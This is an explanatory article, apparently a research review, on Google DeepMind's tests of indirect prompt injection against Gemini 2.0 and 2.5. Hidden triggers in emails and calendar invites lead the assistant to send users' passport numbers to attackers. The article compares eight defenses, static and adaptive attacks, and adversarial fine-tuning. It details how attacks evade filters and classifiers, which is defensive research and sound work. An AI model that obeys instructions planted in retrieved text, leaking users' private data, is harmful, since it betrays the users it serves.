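To test a trigger on many users without exposing anyone's real data, the researchers had Gemini write conversations between a user and an assistant. Each conversation mentions a fictitious secret, such as a passport number, a US Social Security number or a password reset token. The simulated assistant has email and calendar functions.

Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 conversations for each scenario and divided them into training, validation and test sets. The attack software develops triggers on the training set. The researchers compare the finished triggers on the validation set, then use the 500 test cases to measure how well the chosen trigger works in new conversations.

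Choosing and testing a trigger on the same conversations would exaggerate its success rate. If 20 triggers all have a true success rate of 60% and each is tried 500 times, their measured rates will typically differ from 60% by about two percentage points by chance, and the best of the 20 will score around 64%. Testing the chosen trigger on new conversations removes this bias.

The separate test set shows that a trigger can work on new conversations of the same kind, but not that it would work on real ones. Gemini wrote all the conversations, and they probably resemble one another more than real ones do. A trigger developed on some of them may work well on the rest and still fail in a long, disorganized conversation with a real user.

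### Gemini 2.0 gave up the secret in most tests

In every setting, at least one attack succeeded against the undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of test cases. TAP succeeded close to 100% of the time in most settings without seeing any of the model's probabilities, so a company can't rely on hiding them to protect its users.

A strong trigger also cost less than $10 to develop, compared with the $200 that Nasr and colleagues spent extracting text from ChatGPT. For an attacker who sent the trigger to 1,000 people, that would be less than a cent per person.

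Longer secrets were harder to steal, possibly because the model has more characters to copy and a single error makes the attack fail. If it copied each character correctly 99% of the time, it would get a nine-character number right in 91% of cases and a 40-character code in only 67%. The extra length offers some protection for a reset token, which is useless with one wrong character, but a nearly correct passport number could still help a thief.

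*Gemini 2.5* also gives results for older models from the same test framework, using 500 cases with passport numbers. Its figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash differ slightly from those of Shi and colleagues. The table's rates for the 1.5 models are calculated from the changes Google published with the newer models' results.

| Model | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
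| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.2% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.2% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 52.0% | 75.4% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 67.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Two of the three attacks worked less well on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash, and Google concluded that its models were becoming more resistant to some kinds of attack. But the highest success rate among the three rose from 96.2% to 98.4%, so the newer model was no safer against a real attacker, who can choose the method that works best. Averaging the three success rates would have shown a decline and misleadingly suggested progress.

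Google suggests that Gemini 2.0 Flash was more vulnerable to TAP because it was more capable. A model that is better at following a complicated story may also be easier to mislead with one. Google similarly suggests that Actor Critic and TAP succeeded less often on Flash-Lite, a smaller model, because it was less capable, not because it was more secure.

The results for Beam Search only partly fit this explanation. Flash-Lite was more vulnerable than 2.0 Flash to random tokens, which makes sense if random tokens don't require the model to understand a story. But in the 1.5 generation, the larger Pro model was much more vulnerable than Flash. The models also differ in more than capability, and each rate depends on the best trigger the search happened to find. To test the explanation, researchers would need to repeat the searches several times on models that differ only in size.

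Repeated searches would also show how precise the rates are. With 500 test cases, a rate of 68% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. That margin accounts for the choice of test conversations, but not for the chance that another run of TAP would find a much better or worse trigger, especially on a model that resists most triggers.

### What Google had disclosed in January

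The January 2025 post presented an earlier stage of the same framework. It described only the email scenario, with passport and Social Security numbers as examples of secrets, and three of the four attacks, omitting Linear Generation. Google said it aimed to make its attacks as strong as possible because weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. But the post gave no success rates, so it didn't show how vulnerable Gemini was. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced the full report on May 20.

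Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the work interesting but worried about the overall approach. On January 29, he argued that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless in security because an attacker needs only one success, a point Perez and colleagues had also made. For example, if an attacker sends 1,000 emails and each has an independent 1% chance of working, ten will succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%.

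Willison thought Actor Critic revised its triggers until they passed a filter. But Google says the probability comes from the AI system under attack, so the experiment measures how easily that system obeys the trigger. His objection still applies, because it concerns how many attempts an attacker can make, not which part of the system has to stop them. Google acknowledged in the post that no single defense was likely to solve the problem, and proposed combining automated red teaming with monitoring and conventional security measures. Willison doubted that this would be enough to make such assistants safe to release.

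A model clearly needs protection when attacks on it succeed close to 100% of the time. The objection matters more when a defense lowers that rate to a few percent. This would be a large improvement for a user who receives one malicious email, but it would do little to hinder an attacker who can email many people.

### From a test result to a real theft

The tests measured the model without the safeguards of a finished product. Software around the model might block a suspicious email before the model reads it, or ask the user to approve an outgoing message. The rates therefore show what share of attacks those safeguards would have to stop, but not how often an attack on a Google product would succeed.

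Shi and colleagues also assumed that the assistant would retrieve the trigger. In a real attack, the malicious email has to reach the inbox, and the user has to ask for something that leads the assistant to read it. If this happened for one recipient in ten, and the model then obeyed the trigger 98.4% of the time, the attack would succeed against about 10% of recipients. All the invented users had also mentioned the right kind of secret in the same conversation, so the success rate would be lower if some real users had not.

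Other simplifications probably make the test easier for the model. The attack requires only one extra function call, whereas an agent that can browse websites, edit files and send messages could cause harm through a longer series of actions. A longer task would give the model more chances to stop, but it would also give the attacker more places to plant instructions. All the triggers were text, although Gemini can also process images and audio. Google acknowledged in a later post that an injection may be possible without direct input from the user, so the attack may not always depend on the user requesting a summary.

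Finally, Google DeepMind built the model, chose the attacks and decided what counted as success. It had good reasons to attack Gemini as hard as it could, and the high success rates show that it didn't make the test too easy for its own model. Low rates are less reliable, because they may only mean that its four attack methods missed something. Outside tests can reveal such gaps. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, indirect attacks still succeeded 60.0% of the time against the much newer Gemini 3 Pro.

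## Eight defenses tested against fixed and adapted attacks

Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, in two ways. In the static test, the attack software developed its triggers against Gemini without the defense, and the researchers then measured how often those triggers worked with the defense on. In the adaptive test, the defense was on while the software developed its triggers, so it could find ways around the defense.

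Testing every combination takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers used a single scenario. The user asks the assistant to summarize a meeting invitation written by the attacker. The trigger in the invitation is meant to make the assistant copy the user's passport number into the shared calendar event. Without a defense, the three attacks succeeded in 96.8% to 100% of the test cases.

### How the defenses work

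Four of the defenses change the text that the model processes:

- In-context examples explain what a prompt injection is and show how to respond to one. They come before the retrieved text.
- Spotlighting inserts a special token at regular intervals in the retrieved text, and the prompt tells the model not to trust instructions marked this way.
- Paraphrasing uses another model to rewrite the retrieved text first.
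- A closing warning, which comes after the retrieved text, tells the model not to reveal private information.

The other four try to detect an attack:

- A perplexity filter blocks retrieved text that a language model finds hard to predict.
- Self-reflection asks Gemini itself whether the retrieved text and its own response amount to a prompt injection.
- A retrieved-data classifier is a separate model that checks whether Gemini's response follows instructions in the retrieved text.
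- A user-instruction classifier is a separate model that receives the user's request and Gemini's response, but not the retrieved text. It reports an attack if the response makes no sense given the request.

With the detectors, an attack counts as successful only if Gemini sends the passport number and the detector misses it. Each cell in the table gives the success rate in the static test, then the rate in the adaptive test.

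| Defense | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 46.2% → 59.8% | 34.4% → 66.6% | 67.6% → 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 18.0% → 82.4% | 13.0% → 64.8% | 75.2% → 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 53.0% → 31.2% | 17.6% → 4.8% | 77.4% → 95.2% |
| Closing warning | 5.8% → 8.4% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 1.2% → 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 65.4% → 75.0% | 97.8% → 68.0% | 99.8% → 62.4% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% → 54.6% | 21.2% → 66.2% | 18.0% → 26.0% |
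| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2% → 5.0% | 0.4% → 14.8% | 37.6% → 10.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 0.4% → 3.0% |

### Most defenses failed even the static test

Only the warning and the user-instruction classifier stopped nearly all the static attacks. Against each of the other six defenses, at least one attack succeeded more than 44% of the time.

Some defenses worked well against one attack and poorly against another. Paraphrasing cut Beam Search's success rate to 17.6% but TAP's only to 77.4%, probably because a rewrite drops random tokens but preserves the meaning of a request in ordinary language. The same weakness had appeared on Gemini 1.5, where Shi and colleagues' tables show TAP succeeding against paraphrasing 40% of the time on Flash and 36.4% on Pro. They nonetheless write that paraphrasing brought success close to zero for all attacks on Gemini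 1.5.

The perplexity filter was the weakest defense. If a language model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

If every token in a text has a probability of 1 in 10, the text's perplexity is 10. A string of random tokens might have a perplexity of 10,000, but a short one hardly affects the perplexity of a long text. Adding 20 such tokens to 380 ordinary ones raises the perplexity only from 10 to about 14. A filter can avoid this problem by measuring each stretch of 20 tokens separately and using the highest value.

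The researchers set the filter to block 1% of harmless texts, a false-alarm rate they considered high. If one email in 10,000 contained an attack, the filter would block about 100 harmless emails for each attack it received. Even at this setting, TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time and Beam Search 97.8%.

TAP writes ordinary sentences, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect. The Beam Search result is more surprising, because a perplexity filter had caught 69% to 75% of that method's triggers on Gemini 1.5. The difference may arise because the table gives the success rate of the best trigger. A filter that checks only the retrieved text will treat a given trigger the same way in every conversation, so even if it blocks three triggers out of four, the attacker can use the fourth every time.

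### Why the warning comes last

The best static attack succeeded 67.6% of the time against in-context examples but only 5.8% of the time against the closing warning, though both defenses give the model guidance on handling an attack. The defenses differ in both wording and position, so this comparison alone can't show which difference matters.

In an earlier experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the researchers gave the model a description of prompt injection without any examples and attacked it with Actor Critic. When the description was in the opening instructions, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time, nearly the same rate as with no defense. When the description came after the retrieved email, the rate fell to 63.4%. Placing one example of a correctly handled attack after the email lowered the rate to 19.8%, whereas eight examples in the opening instructions had left it at 91.6%.

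This is likely because a trigger can include an instruction to disregard earlier text, but is less effective at canceling an instruction that comes after it. In *META SECALIGN*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) also add text after the retrieved text, but they use that position to repeat the user's request, which they say improves both security and usefulness.

### What the defenses cost the user

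A defense that makes ordinary answers worse is unlikely to reach a product. Shi and colleagues measured this effect on early versions of Gemini 1.5 by having an automatic rater score the quality of 10,000 summaries of spam emails that contained no triggers.

In-context examples, spotlighting and paraphrasing hardly changed the score. On Flash it was 0.287 without a defense and between 0.283 and 0.305 with one of the three. But summarizing spam is an easy test, and the researchers expect paraphrasing to do more damage when a text is complicated or detailed. Paraphrasing also delays the answer, because the main model can't start until the rewrite is finished.

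Spotlighting also increased the share of empty responses from the Flash model under the Actor Critic attack, from 7.8% without a defense to 67.8%. An empty response gives the attacker nothing, but it also leaves the user without an answer. The researchers suggest replacing empty responses with a standard message. They saw no significant increase in empty responses to harmless emails.

False alarms were the main drawback of the detectors. The retrieved-data classifier flagged 82.1% of the harmless cases on Flash and 31.1% on Pro, which would make an assistant nearly useless. Self-reflection flagged none on Flash and 2% on Pro. The classifier's rates may be unusually high because Google had trained it to detect harmful content, and spam often resembles such content. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, the same kind of classifier raised no false alarms on authentic emails.

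That test also included a ninth defense, which was too resource-intensive to try on Gemini. It monitors the model's attention weights for signs that the retrieved text has diverted the model from its task. One setting caught 87% of Beam Search attacks and 69% of Actor Critic attacks, with a 10% false-alarm rate. A stricter setting reduced false alarms but missed more attacks.

The measurements of how the defenses affect normal use leave out the warning and the user-instruction classifier, the two most successful defenses on Gemini 2.0. The warning could stop an assistant from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to, and the classifier could block a legitimate action that looks unrelated to the request. The experiment that moved the description of prompt injection to the end of the prompt also gives some reason for concern, because the change made Gemini 1.5 Flash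 safer but lowered the quality score from 0.29 to 0.20 in one version and 0.12 in another.

Protection may also reduce the quality of newer models' answers. Chen and colleagues tested commercial models that treat tool output as less trustworthy than the user's message. They moved the text accompanying ordinary tasks from the user's message into the output of a dummy tool. The share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's fell from 69.0% to 44.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 67.7% to 64.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers couldn't determine whether the security training or the general design of tool use caused the drop.

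### Attacks that adapt to the defense

All three attacks succeeded more often against in-context examples, spotlighting and self-reflection after they were adapted. Actor Critic's success rate against spotlighting rose the most, from 18.0% to 82.4%. Google DeepMind singled out spotlighting and self-reflection when it announced the results, and warned that testing with static attacks alone gives "a false sense of security".

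Spotlighting is meant to help the model recognize marked text as untrusted, but Shi and colleagues found that it worked mainly by breaking up words. With a marker after every eight characters, "forward the message" becomes "forward ", "the mess" and "age", and a trigger that depended on exact wording may stop working. This protection doesn't last, because an attacker who develops the trigger with the markers in place can keep only wordings that still work. The researchers also expect the defense to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can represent a whole word.

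In the adaptive attacks, TAP's best triggers took between 540 and 3,780 queries to develop, about the same as in the static test.

Shi and colleagues report that the adaptive attack equaled or outperformed the static one in 16 of 24 pairings of attack and defense. One of the 16 is a tie, Beam Search against the user-instruction classifier, where both rates were 0.4%. The tables therefore contain 15 increases, one tie and eight decreases. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported all 16 as increases.

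Counting increases is a crude measure. It gives the same weight to Actor Critic's jump against spotlighting as to its rise from 5.8% to 8.4% against the warning, and two of the eight decreases amount to a single test case out of 500. Comparing the best attack on each defense is more useful, since an attacker can choose which attack to use. By that measure, adaptation made the attacker stronger against six of the eight defenses, all but the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier.

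### When adapting makes an attack worse

The Actor Critic attack succeeded 68.2% of the time against the retrieved-data classifier in the static test but only 5.0% of the time in the adaptive test. The adaptive attack did worse even though its search used 115,260 queries to find its best trigger, about twice as many as the static search.

Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses deprive the attack software of useful feedback. Beam Search, for example, keeps a random token if it makes success more likely. Suppose a good token raises the probability of success from 1% to 2%, but random variation in the paraphrases shifts the measured probability by five percentage points up or down. The software will then keep useless tokens almost as often as useful ones. A detector that blocks every attempt can cause a similar problem, because a nearly successful trigger gets the same result as a hopeless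 one.

Neither effect removes the model's weakness. A working trigger still exists, and the attacker may find it another way, such as by developing it on the undefended model. For example, TAP's success against the perplexity filter fell from 99.8% to 62.4% when the attack was adapted to the filter, but the earlier trigger had passed the filter and would pass it again.

The explanation is still only a suspicion. Self-reflection also returns a yes-or-no verdict, yet all three adaptive attacks did better against it, and some searches may simply have been unlucky. Whatever the cause, the higher of the static and adaptive rates is the better estimate of the danger. For the best attack on each defense, that rate is:

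- 99.8% for the perplexity filter
- 98.4% for in-context examples
- 95.2% for paraphrasing
- 82.4% for spotlighting
- 68.2% for the retrieved-data classifier
- 66.2% for self-reflection
- 10.8% for the warning
- 3.0% for the user-instruction classifier

### Two successes in a favorable scenario

The user-instruction classifier has a design advantage because it never processes the attacker's text directly. A trigger could mislead it only by making Gemini write a misleading function call. The retrieved-data classifier and self-reflection both process the attacker's text, so a trigger could influence them directly.

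But the scenario also made the attack easy for the user-instruction classifier to detect. The user had asked for a summary, which doesn't require changing a calendar event. Shi and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the user asks the assistant to forward work emails to a work account and a trigger replaces the address with the attacker's. The user did request forwarding, so the classifier may miss the attack.

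The warning also suited the scenario, because it tells the model to protect private information, and stealing private information was the only attack in the test. It might do little against a trigger that makes the assistant transfer money. The researchers ran such attacks too but left the results out of their report, saying the general trends were similar. They acknowledge that the warning and the classifiers are probably too closely fitted to this simple setting and may struggle with attacks that require several actions.

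Even in this setting, neither defense stopped every attack. Google later combined the warning with a model it had trained to resist such attacks.

### A lesson from image recognition

The argument for adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to make a mistake. For example, an image classifier might label a picture correctly, then mislabel it after pixel changes that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers proposed many defenses, which other researchers broke.

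Shi and colleagues draw on Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, whose *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes defenses that obstruct the search for an attack without making the model robust. Attackers of image classifiers often follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely. A defense can make the gradient useless without fixing the mistakes. The 2019 paper therefore recommends also testing a defense with attacks developed on other models, much as the static test used triggers from the undefended Gemini.

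A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that simple attacks often work if they target the few components that matter, but no single strategy would have broken all the defenses they studied. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need tuning to each defense.

By that standard, the adaptive attacks on Gemini were fairly weak. The software ran the same three methods against all eight defenses and adapted only through feedback. A person who studied one of the defenses might have designed a better attack against it, so the adaptive rates are best read as minimums.

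The static attacks were stronger than usual. Many static tests use a fixed list of attack templates, but these attacks used triggers that software had optimized against the same Gemini model without its defense. The gap between the static and adaptive results might have been wider with ordinary templates.

### Later studies and a reply

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had bypassed 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The study's 14 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations, and half of them had also worked on the Gemini report.

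Other researchers have obtained similar results. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight published defenses against indirect prompt injection, with a success rate above 50% against each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same gap between static and adaptive results in agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model. It attributes part of the gap to defenses that judge individual pieces of retrieved text instead of checking whether the agent is still doing the user's task. This fits the Gemini results, in which the classifier that compared Gemini's response with the user's request held up best.

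At least one group of defense developers has accepted the criticism. Chen and colleagues, who trained Meta's Llama models to ignore injected instructions, cite the October 2025 study and concede that their model, "similar to all existing defenses", remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. In their own tests on one set of tasks, simple injections succeeded 0.5% of the time against their larger model, but an attack that used the model's internal parameters succeeded 47.3% of the time. They call such an attacker unrealistically strong, which is fair for a model that a company keeps on its own servers but less so for this one, which anyone can download.

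In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary software that checked each response before the user received it survived a long adaptive attack. The researchers hid secrets in a model's prompt and used an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. In over 20,000 attempts against nine setups, the attacker got past every defense that depended on the model's own resistance. The software let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Software can block a secret this way when the secret should never appear in any response. An email assistant is harder to protect, because the user may want it to send private information to someone.

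## Training Gemini 2.5 on the attacks, and what changed

The eight defenses edited Gemini's prompt or checked its output but left the model itself unchanged, so it could still treat a sentence in an email as an instruction from the user. For the next version, Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacks paired with the correct response. Google DeepMind calls this "model hardening".

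### How attacks became training data

The researchers began with a large collection of invented conversations. They varied the tools, the topics and the private information so that the model would learn a general habit rather than a rule specific to passport numbers in emails.

Next, the researchers needed triggers that worked. Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP each produce only a handful per run, so the researchers used those as examples for Linear Generation, in which a language model adapts successful triggers to new situations. It can write many thousands of triggers in the number of steps that another method needs for a few.

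The researchers also needed a correct response to each trigger that had succeeded. They generated a new response with the closing warning in place and kept it if the attack now failed. They then used the user-instruction classifier to discard any response that still followed the trigger instead of the user's request.

Suppose a malicious email gets Gemini to send the user's passport number to a stranger. With the warning added, Gemini instead summarizes the email as asked. The training example consists of the conversation, the email and this summary. The researchers seem to have left out the warning, so the model learns to respond this way without it.

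Using the model's own responses also keeps the training text close to what the model would normally write, which lowers the risk of making it worse at other tasks. But the classifier's mistakes can end up in the training examples, for instance when it approves an email that Gemini forwarded to the wrong address.

Google used these pairs for supervised fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning on attacks. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses, because the model writes its own. Shi and colleagues describe this stage only briefly and don't measure its effect separately.

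The researchers kept some tools out of the training data to test whether the model had learned more than a rule about particular functions. Their published results cover two tools, an email tool that was in the training data and a calendar tool that was not. The test conversations and secrets were also new to the model.

### Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 under the same attacks

The researchers then reran Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP to search for triggers that worked on Gemini 2.5. The table compares the Flash versions of the two models, without any outside defense. In every case the attacker wants a passport number.

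| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 | 46% |
| Email (in training) | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 | 38% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 | 94% |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 5% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 | 38% |
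| Calendar (held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 | 100% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of "approximately 47%". The six differences average 47 percentage points, but a 47% reduction normally means that attacks succeed 47% less often than before. Measured that way, the six reductions average about 54%.

Both averages depend heavily on Beam Search, which accounts for 60% of the total percentage-point fall. Without it, the average fall is 29 points. A real attacker would use TAP, which still worked 53.6% of the time through email and 94.6% through the calendar.

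The small improvement against TAP in the calendar scenario, a fall of 5.4 points, may be due to chance in the search. Two measurements of Gemini 2.0 Flash under Beam Search differ by more than that, in what appears to be the same email scenario. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives a rate of 67.2%, while Shi and colleagues found 74.8%, which is 7.6 points higher.

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 didn't consistently take more queries either. TAP found its best triggers in 2,160 queries for each tool, compared with 2,700 for email and 4,320 for the calendar on Gemini 2.0. Actor Critic needed more queries for email (1,560, up from 540) but fewer for the calendar. In June 2025, Google wrote that its layered approach forces attackers to use methods that are easier to detect or need more resources. The query counts don't show that the training alone had this effect, although the triggers did work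 less often on Gemini 2.5.

### Did the lesson carry over to a new tool?

TAP's success rate fell by almost half for the email tool and hardly at all for the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater capability limited the improvement against attacks in ordinary language, especially TAP. But both tests used the same model, so capability alone doesn't explain why the results differed. Training may have made the model better at resisting TAP's stories in emails but not similar stories in calendar events.

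By contrast, Actor Critic's success rate fell by 38% for both tools, and Beam Search almost stopped working on either. If the training caused these drops, some of it clearly helped with a tool it had not covered. But the tests included only one tool that the training covered and one that it didn't, so they can't show how well such protection usually transfers. The calendar was also the easier target on Gemini 2.0, where all three attacks succeeded more often through it than through email.

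### Old triggers made the model look safer

Before searching for new triggers, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 with triggers developed on Gemini 2.0. They assembled 1,799 prompts containing these triggers, covering all three kinds of secret and five tools that were not in the training data. The triggers succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

The later searches found triggers that succeeded in 94.6% of cases on one new tool. The static test had suggested that the training removed most of the danger and worked well on new tools, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on that test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

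Old triggers can stop working on a new model even if it is no more secure, because attack software selects triggers that work on one particular model. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally vulnerable, with half of all possible triggers working on each, and that whether a trigger works on one is unrelated to whether it works on the other. Triggers selected for the old model will succeed every time on that model but only half the time on the new one.

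Real models are more alike than this, since attacks often transfer between them, but some of the fall from 92% to 18% would probably have happened with any new model. If a reverse test showed that triggers developed on Gemini 2.5 also worked poorly on Gemini 2.0, this would suggest that much of the fall came from the mismatch between models. The same problem arises whenever a company reruns old attacks on each release, because newer models will tend to look safer than the one it developed the attacks on.

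### Training combined with a warning

Shi and colleagues see the training as one of several layers of protection. To test this, they added the closing warning to Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario and attacked it with TAP.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination did better than either measure alone, which supports layering defenses. But nearly all of the protection came from the warning, a few lines of text that are easy to add. With the warning present, going from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 lowered the rate by 4.6 percentage points, or 23 cases in a test set of 500. Shi and colleagues don't specify whether TAP developed its triggers with the warning in place on Gemini 2.5. If it didn't, the 6.2% could be too low.

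The correct responses in the training data came from a model that had received the warning, so successful training should have made Gemini 2.5 behave much the same without it, and adding the warning should have made little difference. But the warning reduced TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%, so for this attack and this tool, the model had not learned to copy that behavior.

The warning may also block sharing that the user wants, so there is still reason to train the model, which could in principle learn to tell a user's request from a stranger's.

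### Did the training cause the improvement?

Besides training Gemini 2.5 on these attacks, Google made it substantially more capable than Gemini 2.0, and any of the changes involved could have affected how it treats text from an email. To isolate the effect of adversarial fine-tuning, researchers would need an ablation, such as running the same searches on two copies of Gemini 2.5 that differ only in whether they were trained on the attacks. Shi and colleagues report no such comparison.

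Indirect evidence suggests that the training helped. Google had been running its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and robustness had not improved in step with capability. Beam Search's success rate through email fell by about 17 percentage points between Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, then by more than 60 points with 2.5 Flash, the first model that Shi and colleagues describe training on the attacks.

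The direction of any error in this comparison is hard to guess. If greater capability makes a model easier to attack, a Gemini 2.5 not trained on the attacks would have been more vulnerable than Gemini 2.0, and the comparison underestimates what the training achieved. But other changes could have made Gemini 2.5 less vulnerable, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. For example, Shi and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that a capable model can resist attacks better when it reasons deliberately about them.

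### Why a better model can be easier to attack

The model has to follow the attacker's instructions closely to hand over a secret in the right form. Many of the triggers contained the word "PLACEHOLDER" and told the model to replace it with the secret, but the model often sent the email with the word still in it.

That failure protected the user, but only because the model was bad at following instructions. A later version that follows them better will also fill in the attacker's form correctly. Shi and colleagues did sometimes find newer models easier to attack than older ones. They warn developers not to mistake a lack of ability for security.

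Attacks that rarely succeed on a weak model can therefore succeed more often once the company improves the model. To separate the two explanations, a test could have the user make the same request as the attacker, such as asking the assistant to email the passport number to a given address. If the assistant does this correctly for the user but refuses the attacker, the refusal is evidence of security, whereas if it fails in both cases, the low success rate is only weak evidence of security.

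Shi and colleagues claim that security won't improve by itself as models get better, and their results from early 2024 onward support this. They don't claim that better models are always less secure, because capability can also help the defense. To resist an attack, a model has to notice that a request came from a document rather than from the user, and judge whether the request makes sense in context.

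### Thousands of triggers may contain only a few tricks

Google tested Gemini 2.5 with Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP, the same three methods that had produced the triggers used to create its training data. The tests generated new triggers, but these were probably similar to the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the training may offer some protection against other methods, but that nobody can measure it while those methods are unknown.

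The number of attacks used in training is also a poor guide to how much the model has learned. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on three attacks that neither had seen.

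The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful attack worked on it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had worked on them before the training, so the rates exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups they tried.

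They attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, it tends to reuse the trick in new words. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. The invisibility questions in the Gopher experiment were an early example of this repetition.

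Linear Generation could have this problem too, since it starts from successful triggers and adapts them. Shi and colleagues praise the variety of its writing styles and scenarios, but triggers that differ in both can still rely on the same trick. They don't report how many different tricks the training data contained. If there were few, that might help explain why TAP, which looks for new stories, remained the most effective attack on Gemini 2.5, although it had also been the strongest before the training.

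The Waterloo team responded with PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on two small models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. As with Gemini, adaptive attacks were much more successful. Attackers that revised their triggers for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

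### What is the evidence that usefulness didn't suffer?

Earlier research often found that training a model on attacks makes it slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues present Gemini 2.5 as a counterexample, and Google DeepMind said the training did not significantly affect the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

The main published evidence on how the training affected general performance is Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score matched other leading models, so the training clearly didn't ruin the model. But it doesn't show whether the model would have done better without the training on attacks, because there was no version of Gemini 2.5 without that training to compare it with. A small loss would also be hard to see, since a model that scored ten points lower on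 LMArena would still win almost 49% of its comparisons with the original.

Votes on chat answers also don't measure the most likely kind of harm, which is that a model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved text may ignore instructions the user wants it to follow. For example, a user might ask the assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from her manager, and the model might ignore them. An LMArena voter who asks for a poem or a travel plan would not see this failure.

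Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave worse answers when part of an ordinary task arrived as tool output, which is closer to the evidence needed. Their result shows that a model can do well in conversation and still handle retrieved text badly, though it doesn't prove that adversarial fine-tuning was responsible.

The attack success rate doesn't measure usefulness either, since a model could score 0% by abandoning the user's task. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on responses that completed the task. They report that Gemini 2.5 frequently ignored the trigger and did what the user wanted, but they give no completion rate. For PIPETTE, the researchers tested one model that completed 61.86% of tasks without attacks before training and 64.95% after. That is a more direct test of whether training keeps a model useful, although the result may not carry over to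 Gemini, which is far larger.

### What Google reports for Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, as its first new flagship since the Gemini 3 series of November 2025. Google called the model its most resilient yet against indirect prompt injection, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, separately assesses jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks and those aimed at chemical and biological harm. The jailbreak results are not evidence about prompt injection, since a model that refuses dangerous requests from its user may still obey a harmless-looking instruction in an email.

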